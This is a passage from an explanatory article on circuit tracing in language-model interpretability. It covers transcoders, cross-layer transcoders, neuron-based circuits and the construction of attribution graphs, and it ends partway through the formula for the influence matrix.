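# Circuit tracing of multi-step reasoning in language models: how it is done and how much it explains

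## Circuit tracing and the problem it addresses

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a language model produced a particular word of its output. Researchers replace parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, run a prompt, and draw a graph of how those units affected one another in producing the answer. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described circuit tracing in two companion papers in March 2025.

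In the introductory example of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered Austin. A person would work this out in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may do the same, or it may have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in its training data.

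Both routes end in "Austin", so we cannot tell from the answer which one the model used. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs while running quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

Asking many more questions helps only up to a point. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because her name and that country often occur together, or because "United States" is a good guess whenever a sentence asks for a country. They judged 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset open to such shortcuts.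 Their own dataset of 7,232 questions excludes every case in which the starting name and the answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. On the remaining questions, when the best models knew both single facts, they answered around 80% correctly if the hidden middle term was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. So some models do sometimes combine facts without writing out the middle step. This doesn't settle whether a model does so on the Dallas prompt, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in ordinary text and such a filter would exclude the question.

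The alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), did this for prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The researchers tested whether the indirect description increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, and then whether stronger recall led the model to make better use of information it had learned about him. For certain types of relation, they found the two-step pathway in more than 80% of prompts. Averaged over all types, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. This kind of test requires researchers to know which middle term to look for, whereas circuit tracing aims to recover the intermediate steps without naming them beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues applied circuit tracing to the Dallas prompt and concluded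 that the model uses a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

### Inside one forward pass

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word, a word fragment or a symbol, and produces one new token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its own result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it.

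Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. For every position it computes an attention pattern, the weights that decide how much that position draws from earlier ones, and it brings information across in those proportions. The second part, the MLP layer (short for "multi-layer perceptron"), works within a single position. It spreads the position's vector out over a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, puts each neuron's value through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results to the stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling that the model applies along the way,

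$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. The plus signs matter a good deal for what follows. Because every part only adds to the stream, its content at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier parts wrote, and a researcher can ask how much each of those contributions fed into a later computation.

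After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each candidate next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A forward pass is one run from prompt to logits. In the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" comes before the final "is", so attention has to carry information from "Dallas" to the final position. If the model takes two steps, a representation of Texas should form in the intermediate layers and help raise the logit for "Austin".

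A model can also write its steps down. It generates text with one forward pass per token, and each pass receives everything written so far, so a model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" can read the word "Texas" on its next pass. This is called chain of thought. Anyone can inspect it, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Steps taken inside a single forward pass don't appear in the text at all. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that models did much worse when they reasoned this way than when they wrote the intermediate answer down. Circuit tracing, as Anthropic introduced it, studies the steps inside a single forward pass. Each graph covers one prompt and the choice of one next token.

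### Why neurons were hard to read, and what replaced them

The obvious way to look for Texas inside the model is to find a neuron that represents it, but a single neuron can have several unrelated meanings. Looking for individual neurons had some success in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves in a given orientation or to dogs' heads from any angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no subtle property that the neuron might be tracking. A neuron with several unrelated meanings is called "polysemantic". Such neurons make the connections between them hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, too many to consider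 one by one.

The problem is worse in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare there, and offers superposition as an explanation. A network may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons. It can still fit them in by giving each concept a direction in the space of neuron activity, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, and keeping these directions almost at right angles to one another. The directions still overlap slightly, so an active concept also looks like a faint activation of others, which is called interference. When most concepts are absent from most inputs, overlapping concepts are seldom active together, and the nonlinear step can filter out the remaining noise.

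Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in networks small enough to check by hand. One network had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it began to represent the others too, in directions that were not all perpendicular. This proves that superposition can happen in a trained network, but not that it is why neurons in large language models are hard to read. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy results apply to larger models. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons took on several meanings even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

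If meanings lie along directions and not along single neurons, one can train a second, much wider network to find those directions. One such network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the model's activity at some point from a large dictionary of learned units, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them inactive on any given input. Many of these units, called features, match something a person can name. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use for such work, one feature responds most strongly to word endings such as "owsky", "kowski" and "chenko", and so appears to detect European surnames, mostly Polish ones. That example comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which mainly addresses the next problem, how to connect features to one another.

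### From early circuits to attribution graphs

The term "circuit" comes from work on image models, where Olah and colleagues used it for a set of features and the weighted connections between them. They showed that such circuits could be read as procedures, such as assembling a car from wheels and windows. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues applied the idea to language models, but only to very small ones with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They called the omission a major weakness and reported much less success in understanding MLP layers than attention.

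Early work on full-sized models avoided the difficulty by treating whole attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and whole MLP layers as the parts of the circuit. The main tool was activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, runs it again on an altered prompt and stores its internal activity, then repeats the first run with one component's activity replaced by the stored value. If the answer changes a lot, that component mattered. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that other researchers had used the technique under the names interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used causal interventions of this general kind to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences where John and Mary go to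 a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Finding it took considerable work, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections. Their algorithm starts at the output and moves backwards, patching one connection at a time and deleting those whose removal makes little difference. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, it kept 68 of some 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

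A circuit of this sort shows where in the model a task happens but reveals little about what passes along the connections, because a head or an MLP layer does many unrelated jobs. Sparse features offer finer detail, but MLP layers make the connections between them hard to trace. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is usually a mixture of a great many neurons, so tracing how one feature affects another across an MLP layer means accounting for all those neurons and the nonlinear function in each. Dunefsky and colleagues instead used transcoders, a kind of network that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activity it receives. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer, so the calculation no longer involves the layer's individual neurons. Within a token position, the effect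 of an earlier feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activity on the prompt multiplied by a connection strength that is the same for every prompt. The researchers tested this on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so the transcoder features did not seem harder to interpret.

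The two Anthropic papers of March 2025 build directly on this work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tries it on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph works in essentially the same way as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues added a transcoder whose features can write to many later layers instead of just one, a way of showing in the graph whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, rules for cutting the graph down, an interface for exploring it, and a routine for checking it against the original model. The scale also increased, to 30 million features in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The patching studies mostly looked for one circuit behind a whole task, averaged over many similar prompts, while an attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt.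 The method can therefore be used on almost any sentence, but the graph for one sentence is not guaranteed to apply to another.

For two months, only Anthropic could use these particular tools. On 29 May 2025 it released *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that builds attribution graphs for models whose weights are public, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, the group behind the interpretability website Neuronpedia, added an interface there that lets anyone type a prompt, generate a graph, and label and share it. Users can also change the value of a feature and see how the output changes. The first examples came from two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. The library's documentation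 now lists Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion, and Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion. Outsiders can now repeat the experiments on public models, but not on Claude.

Circuit-tracing studies mostly follow the same steps. The researcher first chooses the units, usually transcoder features, though *ADAG* (2026), an automated pipeline for describing graphs, uses the model's own MLP neurons. The researcher then builds a graph for one prompt and prunes it with an algorithm, because the full graph is far too large to read. Next, the researcher labels the remaining nodes and groups those that play similar roles. The result is a hypothesis about the model, which the researcher tests by changing the activity of the relevant units and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The last and hardest step is judging how much of the model's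 computation the graph captures.

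## Choosing the units: transcoder features or neurons

Researchers tracing a circuit first have to choose its units. Anthropic's 2025 papers used transcoder features because single neurons had seemed too muddled to interpret. In 2026 several groups, some at Anthropic, went back to neurons and found them much more usable than most of the field had assumed. The choice affects the resources needed to make a graph, the number of steps it contains and how much it leaves unexplained.

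### How a transcoder makes effects add up

Autoencoder features are hard to trace through an MLP layer because each neuron's response to a small change in its input depends on how active it already is, which depends on the rest of the text. A researcher can measure how strongly the feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature on one prompt. But as Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out, this measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect on another prompt, or whether Polish surnames would have any effect there.

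A transcoder avoids this because it replaces the layer. Each of its features has an encoder, which measures how strongly the residual stream points in a certain direction, and a decoder, the vector that the feature adds to the output in proportion to that reading. The only nonlinear step is a threshold inside the feature that sets weak readings to zero. Between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder, the model only adds vectors, apart from attention and rescaling, which Ameisen and colleagues freeze at the values they had on the prompt. A feature's reading before its threshold is then exactly the sum of separate contributions from earlier parts of the network. For example, a reading of 5 could be the sum of 3 from a "Texas" feature and 2 from a "capital" feature.

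### The cross-layer transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues gave each MLP layer its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer $\ell$, for one token position, the activities of the features are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right).$$

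Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer and each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is one feature's encoder. JumpReLU keeps a reading that exceeds a threshold and turns any other into zero. The CLT then estimates the layer's MLP output as

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'},$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that the features of layer $\ell'$ write at layer $\ell$. A feature at layer 3 therefore has one decoder for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. A per-layer transcoder has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$.

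Training adjusts these matrices to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\left\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\| a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The first is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the CLT's estimate and the original MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, summed over all $L$ layers. The second is a penalty on activity, summed over the $N$ features of each layer. Here $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoders of feature $i$ joined into one long vector. Its length multiplied by the feature's activity $a_i^{\ell}$ measures how much the feature writes into the model in total. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a clearly active feature adds about 1 to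 the sum however strong it is, and the sum comes close to the number of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Neither formula rewards features that people can understand or features that lead to the same final prediction as the original model, though the researchers hope for both as side effects.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes. The largest for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. It reproduced the MLP outputs with an error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, but its error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token. Errors build up from layer to layer.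 Even in the 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with the features preserved the most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts.

They also estimated how much computing time other groups would need. Training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip that AI laboratories use to train models. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. A machine with eight H100s would need roughly a day for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger.

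### One layer or many

A CLT takes more compute to train than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, mostly because it has more decoder parameters. The ratio is about half the number of layers, so a CLT for an 18-layer model has roughly nine times as many decoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better on all their measures of feature quality when the number of features was equal. Comparing them at equal training compute is fairer, and there CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others, because they need fewer features to reach a given quality.

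The main gain from using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a shorter graph. In many language models, the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so old information fades in relative terms unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition, while one cross-layer feature can cover them all. In one pair of graphs, for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Long paths are also more fragile, because a single missing feature can prevent the researcher from following one back to the prompt. In another pair of graphs, for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the answer "telephone" could be traced back to the words of the prompt with the CLT, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest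 came from reconstruction errors in both cases.

The same merging can hide steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this path to features at layer 1, which saves the researcher from interpreting nearly the same thing seven times. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the model does work this way, the CLT reaches "Denmark" by a different route, and a reader of its graph would have no reason to suspect it, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. When they perturbed activity in the original model and the replacement model to see whether both responded alike, CLTs and per-layer transcoders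 performed about equally well, so the CLT's shorter graph was no more faithful by this test.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons as a baseline. They set every neuron below a certain activity to zero and built graphs from the rest. Neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder, but they still expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights.

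Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found this baseline too weak because it selects neurons by how active they are, and a very active neuron may have little to do with the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had not reported the obvious test, which was to run the same tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features.

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers", and measured how much more strongly it predicted "like" than "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored every unit's contribution to this difference on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the highest-scoring units, held all the others at their average activity, and measured how much of the difference remained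 on 40 new pairs.

Two changes made neurons competitive. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's value just after the nonlinear function, one step earlier, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the nonlinear function, because it acts on each neuron separately, encourages the network to align its computation with individual neurons, while the entries of the output vector have no such role. They also replaced the usual scoring method, integrated gradients, which averages over several backward passes through the model and gives noisy results in deep networks. The replacement, RelP, needs only one pass and treats the nonlinear steps as fixed, much as an attribution graph does. With both changes, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and disabling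 them removed nearly all of it. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

This result strongly favors neurons, but it is narrow because the comparison was with autoencoder features, not transcoder features, and the task was a choice between two forms of a verb. The connections were also far less compact than the neurons. Keeping just over 80% of the preference took around 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. On questions about state capitals, they picked 23 neurons by hand from a circuit of 257.

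### Transcoder features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compares the two kinds of unit directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski had noticed that graphs built from per-layer transcoders and from neurons often seemed to contain the same nodes. In recent models a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and they treated the two signs as separate units. They then looked for "neuron features", meaning transcoder features whose encoder and decoder directions both nearly match those of a single neuron.

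Such features appeared in all 13 public transcoders the researchers examined, which were for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers they accounted for more than half of all feature activity. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activity rose from 57.9% in the smallest to 82.8% in the largest, although they made up only 5.9% to 37.1% of the features there. In one Gemma layer the researchers measured, a neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. In these cases the transcoder seems to have relearned the neuron and dropped its weaker activity. That would fit with the finding that the passages that activate a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature, while passages from across the neuron's whole range of activity were more mixed.

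Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the faithfulness of neurons by keeping only the most active ones at each layer and setting the rest to zero. This alone worked badly, but after they trained a linear correction for what remained, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. The transcoders still reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, so they infer that some of what a transcoder reconstructs makes no difference to the model's predictions. The comparison isn't quite even, because they trained the correction partly to match the predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction.

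To test which features belong to the model and which are accidents of training, they also trained transcoders from different random starting points and counted the features that recurred. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. The other features were also a poor match for how the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. The paper concludes that only neuron features are stable, but with a million features, slightly under half of the roughly 22,000 that recurred were neuron features. These still produced most of the recurring activity. At either width, most features did not recur, which is a reason to doubt that a transcoder's dictionary is a list of the model's concepts.

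Transcoders clearly did better at representing narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each, selected the single feature or neuron that best indicated its presence. Neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on the usual classification measure. But in the passage that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. A unit can evidently help to detect a phrase without representing it. This also weakens a result in favor of neurons, which had matched or beaten eight transcoders on 113 broader classification tasks using the same kind of score.

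### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. *Zoom In* also described a car detector whose signal spread into unrelated dog neurons, and interpreted this as a way of storing the car for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. He also retrained the same image network with newer architectural parts, keeping its size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

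He argues that many neurons that look mixed developed from one idea. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting the two signs separately. He warns that this share depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one accepts as a single function.

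The more exact companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activity, the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others.

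AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this task was fairly easy because the alternatives were random text. A harder test disabled the neuron and put back the activity the judge predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only for strong activity, where neurons are easiest to describe.

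Those sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share kept fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own model, the test had left untouched one expert that handles every token. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

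These numbers don't contradict Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons, because choosing between "like" and "likes" is a tiny part of predicting text, and all the other neurons stayed at their average activity. But they do show that a transcoder can use far fewer units. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes each token with 235 features but leaves out more than a fifth of the MLP output. Keeping nearly all of a model's predictions with neurons takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

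Another reply to Goodfire questioned the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters recalls that a central reason for interpreting models was to anticipate problems in untested situations. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in those situations. The objection applies equally to transcoders, which also learn from a sample of text.

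### What a neuron writes

Most evidence that neurons mix meanings comes from the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead examines what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, and the context changes only its strength and sign. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases its output promotes the word "John", which connects the seemingly unrelated inputs. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

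Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three standard objections to neurons, and checked their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The first objection is that neurons respond to unrelated things. They reply that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that representations change between layers. They reply that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They partly accept the third, that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so one could still read how the model recalled the fact. A researcher who uses neurons for circuit tracing should therefore label them by their outputs as well as their inputs, and should expect to group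 many of them.

Neurons could be readable even if the evidence for superposition is right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model compresses its concepts in the residual stream but not in its neurons. The stream has to carry everything that any later layer may need, in a vector with far fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, and overlap in both places would create too much interference. This argument is more theoretical than empirical, but it would explain why Arora and colleagues found much larger circuits among the entries of the MLP output, which go straight into the stream, than among the neurons.

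### Matching the units to the budget and the question

Neurons need no training, so a group with no money for it can use them in any model whose weights it has. They leave no reconstruction error, and because they need no retraining when the model changes, they suit a study that compares many stages of the same model's training. They also have uses outside circuit tracing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. In circuit tracing, most of the work is sorting and labelling hundreds of nodes after the circuit is traced, and a researcher will probably want an automated pipeline such as *ADAG* for that.

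Popular open models often already have per-layer transcoders. These are useful for questions about a specific phrase or the early layers, where few features copy neurons, or about the layer at which a step happens. Their quality varies. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token and measured how much of the influence on the output came from the prompt rather than from errors. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons on this measure, but another common type, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each token, did not.

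A CLT is worth training mainly for a group that will study one model on many prompts and wants short graphs. Open software has reduced the resources needed to train one for a small model. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips, using 300 million tokens. Storing the model's activity for such a run would normally take about 20 terabytes, and their library compresses it to about 4. On Llama-3.2-1B and the older GPT-2, its CLTs accounted for 70–80% of the variation in the MLP outputs, and about 80% of the influence in their graphs traced back to the prompt. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also offers a library for training CLTs at scale, and several other libraries handle models the size of GPT-2. Draye and colleagues still call CLTs expensive to train and analyse. They also tried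 to train directly for graphs with less unexplained influence, but the results were unstable, so they went back to minimising reconstruction error.

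## Building and pruning an attribution graph

A trained transcoder approximates a model on text in general, but to trace one answer, researchers need a version that matches the model exactly on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to build this version and turn it into a graph.

### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The researcher first runs the original model on the prompt and records its internal activity, then runs the transcoder on the recorded residual stream to find which features are active at each token position and how strongly. Inactive features are left out of the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 12-token prompt gives about 2,800.

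The active features don't add up exactly to the MLP layers' output. At every layer and token position, the researcher subtracts the transcoder's estimate from the true MLP output and adds the difference back as a fixed vector, called the error term. This keeps errors from building up across layers.

The researcher also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its size, at their values on the prompt. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, each multiplied by a fixed matrix, and normalisation becomes division by a constant. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. Its only nonlinear steps are the thresholds inside the features.

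On the prompt it was built for, this model has the same activity and logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. For example, if an experimenter turned down a "Dallas" feature, the error terms would stay the same even though the activity they represent might have changed. Because attention is also fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

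### The nodes and the choice of output

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Each token of the prompt has an input node. Each feature has a node at every position where it is active, so one feature can appear several times. Each error term has an error node, which has no incoming edges because it is a fixed vector that nothing in the graph explains. Each candidate next token has an output node, which represents its logit.

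The researcher has to decide which candidate next tokens to include in the graph. By default, *circuit-tracer* takes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. When its developers gave Gemma-2-2b the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 0.441. The next four candidates, including "not" and "Fort", had a combined probability of about 0.21. Because the top five cover only about 65%, the default would include all ten tokens.

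A user can also trace the difference between two logits. This helps explain, for example, why the model gave "Austin" a higher logit than "Sacramento", because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

### Computing the edges

An edge measures the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. If the source is a feature, the edge is

$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{s\to t}^{\ell}\;\mathbf{g}_t .$$

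Here $a_s$ is the source's activity on the prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the linear weight that connects it to the target. The vector $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the source's decoder for layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the target's encoder. The sum runs from the source's layer, $\ell_s$, to the layer just before the target's, $\ell_t - 1$. A source with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.75 has an edge of 3.

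The matrix $J_{s\to t}^{\ell}$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's position and layer to the target's, summed over every route. At each layer, the vector can stay at its position in the residual stream unchanged, or an attention head can copy it to a later position, multiplying it by a fixed matrix and by the head's attention weight on this prompt. For an input token or an error term, the token's vector or the error vector replaces the feature's activity and decoders in the formula.

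The edges into a feature add up to its reading before the threshold, $h_t$:

$$h_t = \sum_s e_{s\to t}.$$

This holds because the residual stream is a sum. The local replacement model splits each MLP output into feature contributions and an error term, and frozen attention and normalisation only copy, transform, add and rescale these pieces. The encoder takes the dot product of the stream with one direction, so each piece adds its own share to the result. Many transcoders also have constant bias terms, as in the formulas in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), and the total must include these too.

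For an active feature, this total equals its activity. Some edges can be negative, so a feature with an activity of 5 might receive 8 from sources that promote it and −3 from a source that suppresses it.

The software computes the edges into each target with one backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder. This pass measures how sensitive the target's input is to every earlier part of the residual stream. Multiplying these sensitivities by what each source added to the stream gives all the incoming edges. The software blocks the backward pass at MLP outputs so that each edge contains only the direct effect. If "Dallas" affects "Austin" by activating a Texas feature, this effect appears as two edges, one into the Texas feature and one out of it.

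Two nodes can be connected both directly and through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Features for "Digital" promoted features for writing a D, which promoted features for writing "DAG". The "Digital" features also had direct edges to the output, because attention carried part of what they wrote straight to the final position.

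Each active feature needs its own backward pass, and longer prompts have more active features. *circuit-tracer* therefore traces back from at most 7,500 features by default. Ameisen and colleagues describe how to choose them. The software starts at the output, traces back from the most influential nodes found so far, updates its estimate of which nodes matter, and repeats until it reaches a set number. It treats features it hasn't yet traced as errors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models, uses a similar search. Without it, tracing one target at layer 15 for a 1,024-token image would take about 10,000 backward passes, even before tracing the sources of the features involved.

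### Measuring influence along every path

Edges show only direct effects, but most features affect the output through other features. To measure the whole effect, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of these values over all edges into the same target, so each target's incoming edges sum to 1. The matrix $A$ holds the results, with one row per target and one column per source.

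A path's strength is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A$ contains all paths of one step, $A^2$ all paths of two steps, and so on. Adding them gives the influence matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$
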